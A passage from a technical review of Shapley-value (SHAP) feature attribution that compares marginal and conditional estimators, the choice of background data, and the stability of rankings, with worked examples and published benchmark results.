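An analyst can't sample the extended distribution directly but can approximate it by shuffling each column of the data table separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues run KernelSHAP using the shuffled table for both the rows to be explained and the replacement values, then average the absolute attributions. The SHAP software doesn't need to be changed. In the small example, each feature now gets an average of 1/2, so x1 no longer looks useless.

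KernelSHAP is the most popular way to approximate Shapley values. It evaluates the model for randomly selected subsets S, then fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features S contains. The coefficients are the attributions. According to Theorem 12, if a feature's average on the shuffled table is at most ε, dropping it causes an error below d²(ε + η) on the extended distribution, where η is the gap between this average and the value it would approach with unlimited data.

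The theorem doesn't assume that KernelSHAP's results are close to the true Shapley values. In the limit, its coefficients are also weighted sums of the v(S), with weights for which the earlier proof still works. The advantage is limited, because Lundberg and Lee had already shown that the regression gives exact Shapley values when it includes every subset. The remaining problem is that the theorem doesn't bound η for a given number of rows. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) gives a related estimator with an explicit accuracy guarantee, but η also depends on how well the shuffled rows represent the extended distribution.

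### A small average can still be misleading

Theorems 11 and 12 limit the error on shuffled rows, but the error on real rows can be much larger. Suppose ten features are copies of the same coin toss and an eleventh feature, x11, is a separate toss. The model returns x11 if the ten copies agree and 0 otherwise. The copies agree in every real row, so the output there is always x11.

After shuffling, the ten copies agree in about one row in 512. The average attribution to x11 is about 0.001, and dropping x11 causes a mean squared error of 0.0005 on shuffled rows. On real rows the error is 0.25, which is no better than always guessing 1/2. The usual average over the original data gives x11 about 0.30, so shuffling makes the problem worse in this case. x11 still ranks first after shuffling, but an analyst who uses a fixed cutoff could drop the only feature that matters.

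In general, the error on real rows can be up to R times the error on shuffled rows, where R is the largest ratio of a combination's real probability to its probability after shuffling. In this example, R is 512. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), a paper on estimating attributions, assumes that similar ratios are bounded, but they are unbounded for two correlated normal features.

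If a feature's attribution is exactly zero across the extended support, it is safe to conclude that the model ignores the feature on real inputs, because every real input belongs to that support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed their procedure to make a common practice reliable. They don't recommend it as a first choice for selecting features and note that better methods exist.

### Redundant features

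Shuffling can also make an analyst keep a redundant feature. In an example from *Null importance*, two features are always equal and the model is f = ½x1 + ½x2, so either feature is enough to predict the output for every real input. If both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, each gets an average attribution of 1/4 on the shuffled table, and the analyst keeps both. If the model were f = x1 instead, x2 would get zero and the analyst would drop it.

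The stroke model contains a less obvious redundancy. Zhang and colleagues calculated a variable called normalised water uptake from the CT density of the affected side of the brain and that of the healthy side:

NWU = (1 − affected density / healthy density) × 100%

All three variables are in the final model, although any two determine the third. The researchers had a rule for removing one of two highly correlated variables, but this can miss a relationship among three. Shuffling the columns would produce patients whose water uptake contradicts their densities. If the model responds to each column separately, all three could have large average attributions.

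Measuring each feature's contribution to predictive accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), x2 is x1 plus noise, x3 is x2 plus noise, and the outcome is x3 plus noise, where x1 and each noise term have variance 1. x1 is useless once x3 is known, but it can help when x3 is unknown, so its Shapley value is 1/3 out of the 3 units of variance that the features explain. The paper proposes replacing the Shapley average with a feature's smallest contribution to any subset, which is zero for x1. However, *Null importance* reports that this method also gives zero to features that matter only in combination, because each contributes nothing on its own.

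In another simulation, *Null importance* used 500 rows with three pairs of nearly identical features and twelve irrelevant ones. The outcome depended on the average of each pair. Permutation importance gave both members of each pair high scores. Dropping each feature in turn and refitting the model gave all six scores about as low as those of the irrelevant features. SHAP's documentation recommends training separate models on pairs of features to detect redundancy, then displaying redundant features as a group.

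### What does it mean to ignore a feature?

A model ignores a feature on all inputs if changing that feature alone, to any value, never changes the output. The model f = x1 ignores x2 in this sense, but ½x1 + ½x2 doesn't, because changing x2 from 1 to 0 in the input (1,1) lowers its output from 1 to ½.

In a weaker sense, a model ignores a feature if the other features determine its output on all real inputs. Each feature in ½x1 + ½x2 meets this condition if x1 and x2 are always equal on real inputs, but it would be clearer to call such a feature redundant. To drop x2, someone has to rewrite the model to use x1 instead, or train a new one. The weaker sense may suit a hospital that wants to stop paying for an unnecessary test, but an auditor who asks whether software responds to a particular field needs the stricter one.

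Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, treat every combination of feature values as equally likely. They report that even exact Shapley values can then give a feature with no influence on a prediction more credit than the most influential one. This doesn't contradict Theorem 6, because their finding concerns individual predictions. If every combination is possible, a feature the model uses can't get a zero attribution for every combination.

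Conditional attributions can show that a feature is redundant on real inputs. The variance argument above also applies to these attributions under the population distribution, because it only requires v(S) to be a conditional mean. If a feature's average conditional attribution is ε and the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, dropping the feature and using the best function of the others causes a mean squared error of at most dε/2 on real inputs. But a redundant feature need not get a zero attribution. In the coin example, the two features get equal, nonzero attributions, so the analyst drops neither. The error bound also requires the attributions to be computed with the true conditional distributions.

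## Can the conditional distribution be estimated well enough from a sample?

A conditional attribution requires the averages E[f(X) | x_S], which an analyst can only estimate from a sample. Exact row matching makes no assumptions about the population, but it gives every feature equal credit when the input's values are unique in the sample. All the alternatives use an assumption about the population to let rows that don't match the input contribute to the estimate. This reduces the error from having too few rows, but adds error if the assumption is wrong.

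### Two kinds of error

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, separate the two errors. Let v be the true conditional value function, v_N a method's estimate of it from N rows, and v_∞ the value that the same method would approach with unlimited data. If φ(v) stands for the attributions that the Shapley formula gives for v, then

φ(v_N) − φ(v) = [φ(v_N) − φ(v_∞)] + [φ(v_∞) − φ(v)]

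The first bracket is the observation bias, which comes from the limited sample. Statisticians would call much of it noise, because it changes from sample to sample. The second bracket is the structural bias, which comes from the method's assumptions and remains however much data the analyst collects.

Zhao and colleagues call an explanation over-informative if its observation bias is large. In their example, the model is f = 10·x2, and the two features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One of the 100 rows in the sample is (5,1), and no other row has x1 = 5. Exact matching therefore estimates v({1}) as 10, although the true value is 0. As a result, x1 gets an attribution of about 5 even though the model does not use it.

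An explanation is under-informative if its structural bias is large. Suppose x1 is always twice x2, for example because a table lists the same price in two currencies. The models 10·x1 + x2 and x1 + 19·x2 both equal 21·x2 on every possible input. If the means are zero, the marginal attributions at (2,1) are 20 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 19 for the second. For both models, the conditional attributions are 10.5 each. Zhao and colleagues therefore count the marginal results as errors. This is fair only if the analyst wanted conditional attributions.

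They misclassify exact matching in their own example. They write that it has no structural bias because it converges to the true average as the sample grows, which is true if the features take a limited number of values. But the features in the example are continuous, so no further row will ever have x1 = 5 exactly, and the estimate stays at 10 with unlimited data. The error of 5 is therefore structural by their definitions.

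A method that lets distant rows influence the estimate has more data to average, but those rows may follow a different pattern from the input.

### Weighting rows or assuming a distribution

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* describes and tests many estimators, including three from Aas and colleagues. One of these gives more weight to training rows near the input. For each subset S, it measures the distance from the input to every training row on the known features, adjusting for their variances and correlations. A bell-shaped curve converts the distances into weights. The method keeps the rows with the largest weights, enough to make up, say, 95% of the total. It then inserts the input's known values into those rows, evaluates f on each and takes the weighted average.

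The width of the curve determines which kind of error is larger. A very narrow curve gives nearly all the weight to exact matches, while a very wide one leads to a marginal attribution.

The Gaussian method instead assumes that the features are jointly normal. The analyst estimates their means and covariances from the training data, and a standard formula gives the distribution of the missing features for any known values. If two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the known one equals 1, the other has mean 0.8 and variance 0.36. The analyst draws replacements for the missing features from this distribution and averages the model's outputs. For eight features, the method estimates only 8 means and 36 variances and covariances, and every row helps to estimate them. Its observation bias is therefore small even when the subset S is large and no other row has the same values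 for the features in S.

The copula method relaxes the Gaussian assumption by first converting each feature to normal scores. It then draws the missing scores with the Gaussian formula and converts them back to the original units. This handles skewed features, but the scores must still be jointly normal.

The Gaussian and copula methods can both miss a relationship completely. Suppose x1 is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, x2 is always x1², and the model is f = x2. At the input (2,4), the output is 4, which is 3 above the average of 1. Knowing either feature is enough to determine the output, so each should get half of the difference, 1.5. But x1 and x2 are uncorrelated, because positive and negative values of x1 cancel out. The Gaussian method therefore treats them as independent and gives 0 to x1 and 3 to x2. The copula method does the same, because the normal scores are also uncorrelated.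 A larger sample would not help, because both correlations are zero in the population.

### Filling in the missing features

Generative methods learn to fill in the missing features without assuming a particular formula for their distribution. In a simple version, the analyst grows a decision tree for each subset S. The tree splits the training rows on the known features, so that rows in the same leaf have similar values of the missing ones. The input's known values lead to one leaf, and the method draws the missing values from the rows in that leaf. This also works for categorical features, but d features require 2^d − 2 trees.

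Frye and colleagues use a single neural network, a masked variational autoencoder, for all subsets of features. Its encoder turns a complete row into a distribution over short codes, and its decoder turns a code back into a row. A second, masked encoder receives only the known features and is trained to produce codes similar to those for the complete row. To fill in the missing features, the analyst draws a code from the masked encoder and decodes it.

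Yeh and colleagues found that the decoded row may not match the known features. They trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and hid parts of each picture. When it filled in the hidden parts, the network sometimes also changed the colour of a truck's cab or a dog's ear, even though it had received those pixels. The analyst can put the original pixels back before evaluating f, but the generated parts may then not match them. This can make the input unrealistic, which the conditional method was supposed to avoid.

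### Why a perfect fit is a bad sign

Regression methods skip the replacements and predict v(S) directly. This works because E[f(X) | x_S] is the prediction of f(X) from x_S with the lowest expected squared error. An analyst can train a separate model for each subset, with the known features as inputs and f(x) as the outcome. Frye and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs less computation, a single surrogate model g for all subsets. During training they repeatedly hide a random set of features, replace them with a value that doesn't occur in the data, and train g to predict f(x) from the remaining features.

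Yeh and colleagues prove that a surrogate that fits the sample perfectly gives the same answers as exact matching. For a given S and x_S, the surrogate returns one number, and only the rows that share x_S affect the training error there. Their squared error is smallest when that number is their average output. A flexible enough surrogate can reach this minimum separately for every S and every x_S in the sample. In the earlier example with f = 10·x1 and five independent features, such a surrogate returns 9 when given only x2 = 0.4713, although the population average is 5.

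A surrogate is useful only because something prevents it from fitting this well. The analyst can make the network smaller, penalise large weights, or stop training when the error on held-out rows begins to rise. These restrictions, called regularisation, make the surrogate give similar answers for similar inputs, but too much regularisation produces structural bias. For a new person whose known values match no training row, the surrogate's answer depends entirely on how it generalises. The proposition doesn't determine that answer, because the training error doesn't depend on it.

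Yeh and colleagues also object that the surrogate is trained on the model's outputs only at the sampled rows. They write that the true conditional expectation should depend on the model's behaviour off the data manifold. This is wrong, because impossible inputs have no effect on a conditional expectation. But possible inputs that are not in the sample do affect it, and the surrogate has no information about the model's outputs there. Methods that fill in the missing features can evaluate f at such inputs.

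In an appendix, they tested several estimators on the case described earlier, with f = 10·x1 − 10·x2, three independent normal features and the input (3, −3, 10). They divided the credit for the unused x3 by the average credit for x1 and x2, so the correct ratio is 0. The surrogate was a nearest-neighbour regression. Its ratio was above 1 with 1,000 rows and still above 1 with 100,000 rows, but getting closer to 1, as the proposition predicts.

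Another estimator assumed that the population is a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each row with variance 1 for every feature. Its ratio fell from above 1 to nearly 0 once the sample exceeded 10,000 rows. The fall probably comes from the random draws that Yeh and colleagues used to approximate the averages, because the ratio should be about 2 even in a sample of that size. No other row has x3 anywhere near 10, so the input's own row has nearly all the weight when x3 is known, and v({3}) is about 60. With x1 or x2 alone, v is about 30. The Shapley formula therefore gives attributions of about 15, 15 and 30.

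The test is also extreme, because a value ten standard deviations from the mean practically never occurs. Zhao and colleagues ran a milder version on two real datasets, hourly bicycle rentals and US census incomes. They added a column of pure noise with values near 0 in 99.9% of rows and near 10 in the rest. The column is independent of everything else, so its conditional attribution should be zero. A surrogate trained on the full training set still gave it high importance for rows with values near 10. The training sets had 15,379 and 32,561 rows, so about 15 and 33 of them had values near 10.

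They also checked whether redundant features get equal credit. The census data include weekly working hours, and they added a column giving the same quantity in minutes. Each column determines the other, so their conditional attributions must be equal. The marginal method gave all the credit to hours. The surrogate gave some credit to both, but in unequal amounts, so its estimates contained an error. An analyst can run both checks on any dataset, because the noise column should get zero credit and the copies equal credit whatever the population.

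In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared attributions computed from smaller samples with those computed from the full training set. The marginal attributions hardly changed beyond 1,000 rows. On the census data, the surrogate's attributions at 10,000 rows still differed much more from their full-training-set values than the other methods' did. This difference probably understates the surrogate's observation bias, because the full training set is itself a finite sample.

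### How the estimators compare

*A Comparative Study* first used simulated data, for which the researchers could calculate the correct attributions. The data had eight jointly normal features, with 1,000 training rows and 250 inputs to explain. The correlation between neighbouring features ranged from 0 to 0.9, and the models ranged from linear regressions to nonlinear models with interactions. When the features were correlated, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, as expected, because the data met their assumptions. With skewed features, the Gaussian method did worse, and a generative network called VAEAC was usually second only to the method that assumed the right distribution.

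Changing the sample size shows the trade-off. Relative to the other methods, assuming independence became more accurate with only 100 training rows and less accurate with 5,000 or 20,000. More data reduced the other methods' observation bias but could not correct the false assumption of independence.

For real data the correct attributions are unknown, so the researchers used a score that Frye and colleagues had proposed. It is the mean squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S), taken over held-out rows and all subsets except the empty and the complete one. Even the true v(S) has a positive score, because the known features don't fully determine f(x). But this minimum is the same for every method, and

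score = minimum score + mean squared error in v(S)

So the difference between two methods' scores estimates the difference between their errors. Held-out rows matter because, if all values were unique, exact matching would have a perfect score of zero on the training rows.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* added TabPFN to the comparison in 2026, using the same datasets and models. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes a training table as input and predicts the outcomes for new rows without further training. For each subset S, the researchers gave it only the columns in S, with f(x) as the outcome. This avoids training a separate model for every subset.

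The table combines results from both studies. Lower scores are better. The abalone data concern the age of shellfish, and their features have an average correlation of 0.89. The average correlation is 0.35 for the diabetes data, 0.20 for the wine data and 0.06 for the numerical features in the census data.

| Estimator | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine, 11 features | Census, 14 features |
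|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (marginal) | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Weighted nearby rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Generative network (VAEAC) | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| A random forest per subset | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Single surrogate, as in Frye and colleagues | 1.244 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
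| TabPFN per subset | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

On the abalone data, the marginal method's score is about 7.5 higher than TabPFN's, so its mean squared error in v(S) must be at least about 7.5. That is a typical error of 2.7 or more in the units of the model's output, so assuming independence is clearly a poor way to estimate conditional attributions here.

A bad estimate of the conditional distribution can give worse results than not estimating it at all. The single surrogate has a higher (worse) score than the marginal method on both the wine and the census data. An improved network that also receives a list of the missing features reduced the census score from 0.085 to 0.045, still slightly above the marginal method's 0.041.

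No method is best in every case, and the researchers advise choosing a regression method similar to the model being explained. The wine model is a random forest, and separate random forests estimate its averages best. They improve on the marginal score by 0.074, while the best version of TabPFN improves on it by only 0.016. The researchers who tested TabPFN describe it as only slightly worse than tree-based methods on models of this kind, which understates the gap for wine.

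The diabetes data is close to normally distributed and the model is linear in the features, so the model's conditional averages are close to linear. Even a separate linear regression for each subset scores 0.126 on this data and takes two seconds.

For the census data, training a boosted tree model for each of 16,382 subsets gave the best score, 0.026, but took 35 days of processor time. TabPFN took about 11 hours on a graphics card in its faster setting and scored 0.029 or 0.030. The researchers tried to save time by giving TabPFN the complete training table and marking features as missing only in the rows to be predicted, but it then performed poorly. They suspect this is because the artificial tables TabPFN was trained on seldom had entire columns missing.

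These comparisons can show that one estimate is better than another, but not that the best one is good enough. Nobody knows the minimum score for a real dataset, so TabPFN's 1.136 for abalone could be almost perfect or still far off. The score also averages over all rows and subsets, which can hide large errors for unusual rows. It measures errors in v(S), which may cancel out or add up in the Shapley formula. Still, in the simulations, methods with low scores tended to produce accurate attributions.

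### Measuring the drift

Zhao and colleagues suggest a different check for methods that draw replacements from an assumed distribution, which is to compare the rows such a method creates with real rows. To create a row, they choose the number of known features at random from 0 to d − 1, choose that many features, take their values from a real row and let the method replace the rest. They then train a classifier to tell real rows from artificial ones and measure drift as the total variation distance between its scores for the two groups. This distance is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

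| Source of the replacements | Drift, bicycle data | Drift, census data |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.578 | 0.524 |
| Fixed baseline | 0.696 | 0.804 |
| Product of single-feature distributions | 0.770 | 0.729 |
| Uniform over each feature's range | 0.868 | 0.903 |

The classifier gave real training and test rows similar scores, so it was not simply recognising rows it had seen. With a cutoff of 0.3, it labelled 54% of the marginal method's rows for the bicycle data and 45% for the census data as outside the population. These percentages depend on the cutoff, and the classifier cannot distinguish an impossible row from a rare one.

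Drift also differs from error in the attributions because it doesn't depend on the model. For the linear model with correlated features discussed earlier, the marginal and conditional attributions differ by (r/2)(β_3 x_2 − β_2 x_3). If the two features have equal coefficients and equal values, this difference is zero even when r is close to 1 and the drift is large.

### Methods that avoid the conditional distribution

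As mentioned earlier, Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the probability density p of the input, which avoids conditional distributions. Their joint baseline value function is

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) · p(x_S, x′_rest)

where x′ is a fixed baseline. They derive it from seven axioms. It must be linear in both f and p, and treat two features alike if f, p, the input and the baseline do. A feature is irrelevant only if neither f nor p depends on it. With nothing known, v may depend only on f and p at the baseline, and for any S it may depend only on inputs that share x_S. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′). Finally, if two models differ by at most ε after multiplication by p, their values of v(S) may differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε.

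The last axiom rules out the other value functions. With a fixed baseline, the value can depend on the model's output at an input with almost no density, where two models may differ greatly. A conditional average divides by the density of x_S, which can also be tiny. Yeh and colleagues say that only their function satisfies the axioms. Efficiency is needed at least to fix the scale, because 2·f·p satisfies the other six axioms, but they say that the proof doesn't need it.

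Even for a constant model, such attributions are open to the objection that they explain the product of f and p rather than the model. Suppose (1,1) has probability 0.9, (0,0) has probability 0.1, and the model returns 1 for everyone. With (0,0) as the baseline, v is 0.1 when nothing is known, 0 when one feature is known and 0.9 when both are. Each feature of (1,1) therefore gets 0.4, although the model ignores both, because the attribution measures how common the input is. A model that returns 0 for everyone gets zero attributions, so adding a constant to the output changes these attributions, though it wouldn't change marginal or conditional ones.

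The method takes less computation than a surrogate because it needs only a density, up to a constant factor. Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real inputs from ones with baseline values inserted, then estimate the density from the classifier's odds. If the classifier gives an input a 90% chance of being real, the odds are 9 to 1 and the input's relative density is 9. On photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, training this classifier took 74 seconds, and training a surrogate took 2,976 seconds.

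Yeh and colleagues then removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured the area under the curve of the remaining value, where a smaller area is better. The joint baseline method did best when the value was f·p, with 0.207 against 0.270 for an ordinary fixed baseline. For the model's output alone, the ordinary baseline did best, with 0.504 against 0.549. To save time, they had also set v(S) to zero whenever fewer than 80% of the pixels were known, because such pictures have little density. Most steps in the Shapley formula then contribute nothing, and the attributions describe only nearly complete pictures.

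Taufiq and colleagues average the model's outputs over only the altered rows that fall inside a region Z of realistic inputs. They prove that the resulting value function is the closest to the marginal version among those that average the model's outputs over some distribution and are robust to changes in the model outside Z.

The method can still leave too few rows to average, even though it doesn't model any conditional distribution. If 1% of the altered rows fall inside Z, a reference sample of 1,000 leaves ten. An exact constraint can eliminate nearly all the altered rows, as with the telescope feature DENS, which depends on the size, width and length of the image. A larger Z keeps more rows but admits less realistic ones. Choosing the width of the curve in the weighting method involves much the same trade-off.

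DFAX, a method from Li and Ting (2026), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, uses neither altered rows nor the Shapley formula. They require an explanation to come from the unmodified dataset, which rules out the usual marginal calculation. DFAX divides the rows according to the class that the model predicts for them. For each feature s, it then compares how common the input's value is in the two groups:

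score of s = p_s(x_s | predicted class) − p_s(x_s | all other classes)

The method estimates each density by averaging bell-shaped curves, one centred on each row's value. It handles one feature at a time, so it doesn't need rows that match on several features. It also doesn't need the model once the predictions for the dataset are available.

Li and Ting compared DFAX with five other methods on ten tabular, text and image datasets. They replaced features with random numbers, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the average predicted probability of the original class. A good ranking makes this probability fall quickly, so a lower average is better. DFAX averaged 0.324, compared with 0.460 for the best competitor, 0.525 for SHAP with altered rows and 0.571 for a random ranking. In the opposite test, which restores the highest-ranked features first, a higher average is better. DFAX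 averaged 0.771 and SHAP 0.546, which was worse than a random ranking at 0.584. DFAX was also the fastest method on the three datasets they timed.

None of the competitors estimated conditional Shapley values, so the results don't show that DFAX is a better choice than the estimators in the table above. DFAX's scores also don't add up to the prediction, and they can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and the model predicts class 1 if they differ and class 0 otherwise. Within each class, each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. DFAX therefore gives both features a score of zero, although the prediction depends on both. At (1,0), their conditional Shapley values are 1/4 each.

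## How much does an attribution change with the reference data?

The marginal method avoids conditional distributions, but the analyst still has to choose the rows that supply the replacement values, known as background data in SHAP software. This choice affects attributions partly through random sampling variation, which shrinks as the number of rows grows, and partly through the population the rows come from.

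### How many background rows are enough?

A marginal attribution is an average of fixed-baseline attributions, one for each background row. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use this to compute confidence intervals. If a feature's attribution has a standard deviation of s from one background row to the next, the average over m independently drawn rows has a standard error of

s / √m

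Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rows and four times as many model evaluations. The same formula applies to the difference between two features' attributions, which determines their order. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 between rows. With 100 rows its standard error is 0.02, so the order is reliable only if the two attributions differ by about 0.04 or more. If they differ by only 0.01, ordering them reliably takes about 1,600 rows.

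SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 rows of background data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested this with a neural network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die. For each of several sizes between 100 and 1,000 rows, they drew 100 background samples and used each one to explain the predictions for the same 13,476 patients. The variances they report imply that, with 100 rows, the attribution to age had a typical standard deviation of about 0.11 between draws, which is more than the overall death rate of 9%. With 1,000 rows, the standard deviation was about 0.03.

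Using ten times as many rows should reduce the variance to a tenth. Across the 21 variables, it fell by factors of between 5 and 23. An exact tenfold drop was unlikely because the variances are rough estimates and the software only approximates Shapley values.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by total absolute attribution and split each ranking into quarters. They compared the same quarter across rankings using the Jaccard index, the number of variables in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With 1,000 rows, the index averaged 0.94 for the top quarter, 0.86 and 0.91 for the middle two, and 0.99 for the bottom one. They conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than those in between. But some of this pattern comes from the measure, because only variables in the middle quarters can leave their quarter by moving either up or down.

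### Why average rankings look more stable

In a linear model, the marginal attribution to feature i is β_i times the difference between x_i and the feature's background mean. If that mean is wrong by e, everyone's attribution is wrong by β_i·e, and explaining more people doesn't reduce the error. The error mostly cancels in an average of absolute attributions, because the absolute values rise for people on one side of the mean and fall for people on the other. For a normally distributed feature with variance 1 and 100 background rows, e is typically about 0.1, which changes each person's attribution by 0.1·β_i but the average absolute attribution by only about 0.5%.

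This helps explain why analysts who look only at average rankings find small backgrounds sufficient. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute, reports negligible differences between 150 and 200 background rows. *φ-Table* (2025) reports stable rankings from small samples, but it varied the number of rows explained, not the number of background rows.

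Other measurements are less reassuring. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, which concerns the risks of radiotherapy, used backgrounds of 30 cases and found an average Jaccard index of 0.433 between top-ten lists, so two lists typically shared about six features. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, agreement on the top five features rose from 0.78 with 25 background rows to 0.87 with 100 and 0.88 with 200. It then fell slightly with 500, probably by chance, since the paper used only ten samples of each size.

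In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined individual predictions from models including a transformer network that uses ten features to predict whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments. They drew 100 background rows five times and compared every pair of runs for 9,000 borrowers. The set of top three features differed in 49% of the comparisons, and the top feature differed in 43%. With 1,600 rows, the top three still differed in 19%. The software evaluated every subset of the ten features, so these differences came from the choice of background rows. The attributions moved little, but many were small and close together, so a slight change was enough to reorder them.

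In another dataset, two explanations for an applicant with a 94% predicted probability of being a bad credit risk had no top-three features in common. One listed credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, and the other listed savings, checking account status and credit history. The background may not be the only cause, because the software sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets of the 16 features. Even with all 790 training rows as the background, the top three features differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for neural networks.

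### Choosing the rows more carefully

An analyst can pick a small set of background rows that represents the whole dataset well, instead of drawing rows at random. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses kernel thinning, an algorithm that selects rows so that the averages of many smooth functions stay close to their averages over the full data. Across five datasets and four explanation methods, kernel thinning reduced the error by 20% to 45% compared with the same number of random rows. Random sampling often needed two to three times as many rows to reach the same accuracy. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second.

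Baniecki and colleagues measured error against attributions computed with the full dataset. Kernel thinning can therefore bring attributions closer to those from the full dataset, but it cannot correct a dataset that misrepresents the population.

Hwang and colleagues found less benefit from kernel thinning on the borrower data, which both groups used. Depending on the model, the average distance from the full-background attributions was 0.006 to 0.009 with kernel thinning and 0.006 to 0.010 with random rows. For a decision tree, kernel thinning got the top three features wrong in 16% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. Kernel thinning matches the averages of smooth functions, which may not help much with a tree because its output jumps at every split.

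Another common shortcut is to group the rows with k-means clustering and use the cluster centres as the background. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, this made repeated runs agree closely, but for the decision tree the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons. The model's output at a cluster centre can differ from its average output over the rows in that cluster. For example, if the model is f = x² and half the rows have x = 0 and half have x = 2, the average output is 2. A single cluster centre at x = 1 gives an output of 1, which makes the attribution to x too large by 1 for every input.

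### An attribution as a function of the distribution

*The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how far an attribution could move if the population distribution is uncertain. It assumes that the features are independent and that each is 0 or 1, so the distribution is fully described by each feature's probability p of being 1.

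Their example is a classifier with features x, y and z that returns 1 if at most one of them equals 1, and otherwise returns 0. The input to explain is (0,0,0). Learning that z = 0 raises the expected output by an amount that depends on what is already known:

| Already known | Contribution of z | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | p_z (p_x + p_y − 2p_x p_y) | 1/3 |
| x | p_y p_z | 1/6 |
| y | p_x p_z | 1/6 |
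| x and y | 0 | 1/3 |

The first entry is the probability that z and exactly one other feature would have been 1. The last is zero because a single unknown feature cannot change the output when the other two are 0. The weighted sum is

φ_z = p_z (3p_x + 3p_y − 4p_x p_y) / 6

Cifuentes and colleagues call this the SHAP polynomial. The polynomial for y is the polynomial for x with the letters exchanged. If p_x and p_y are both 1/2, the attributions are as follows.

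| p_z | Attribution to z | Attribution to x and to y |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.083 | 0.146 |
| 1/2 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 3/4 | 0.250 | 0.188 |

The classifier treats the three features identically, and all three have the value 0 in this input. But z ranks last if p_z is below 1/2 and first if p_z is above 1/2. When most people have z = 1, learning that this person has z = 0 rules out more of the cases that the classifier would have rejected.

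### Why the extremes are at the corners

Suppose the analyst knows only that each probability lies in some interval. With three features, the possible distributions form a box. The largest and smallest attributions are always at corners of this box, where every probability is at one end of its interval.

This is because no probability in the polynomial has a power above one. Each v(S) is a sum of products that contain one factor, p or 1 − p, for each unknown feature. If the other probabilities stay fixed, the attribution is therefore a straight line in p_z, so it is highest at one end of the interval. Moving p_z to that end, then doing the same for p_x and p_y, leads to a corner without lowering the attribution.

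For example, let p_x lie between 1/3 and 1/2 and p_z between 1/3 and 2/3, with p_y known to be 1. Then φ_z = p_z(3 − p_x)/6. The maximum is 8/27, or about 0.30, at p_x = 1/3 and p_z = 2/3. The minimum is 5/36, or about 0.14, at p_x = 1/2 and p_z = 1/3. Raising p_x lowers φ_z here, but would raise φ_z if p_y were below 3/4. Whether the maximum falls at the upper or lower end of one probability's range can thus depend on the other probabilities, so the analyst cannot choose each end separately. With d features there are up to 2^d combinations of endpoints to check.

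Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attribution can reach a given threshold is NP-complete, even for decision trees. A proposed answer fixes each feature's probability at one end of its range, and when the features are independent, the tree's attribution can then be computed in polynomial time. To show that finding an answer is hard, they use the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some k points of a network touch all its connections. They give each point a feature whose probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and treat a probability of 0 as selecting that point. They then build a tree whose attribution falls a little with every selected point and a lot with every connection that has no selected end. The attribution can reach a certain threshold only if a set of at most k points touches every connection. A fast method for finding the largest attribution would therefore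 solve the vertex cover problem too.

It is also NP-complete to decide whether an attribution can be positive for one distribution in the box and negative for another. But with eight features there are only 256 corners, so a computer can check them all.

### Rankings in the California housing data

Cifuentes and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 20,640 Californian housing districts. They converted its eight features to yes-or-no values, mostly by splitting at the average, and trained a decision tree to predict whether house values were above average. The tree was 80% accurate. To imitate an analyst with limited data, they drew five samples of a given size and recorded how often each feature equalled 1. The interval for each probability was the median of the five results plus or minus their standard deviation. They then computed attributions for 20 randomly chosen districts at every corner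 of the box formed by these intervals.

With samples of 12.8% of the data, the full ranking of the eight features still depended on the distribution for 10 of the 20 districts. With samples of 6.4%, the top three features depended on it for four districts. A 12.8% sample contains about 2,600 rows, so its estimate of the share of districts with a common feature is typically off by only about one percentage point. Rankings that change this easily must contain near-ties, and one near-tie among the eight features is enough to change the full ranking.

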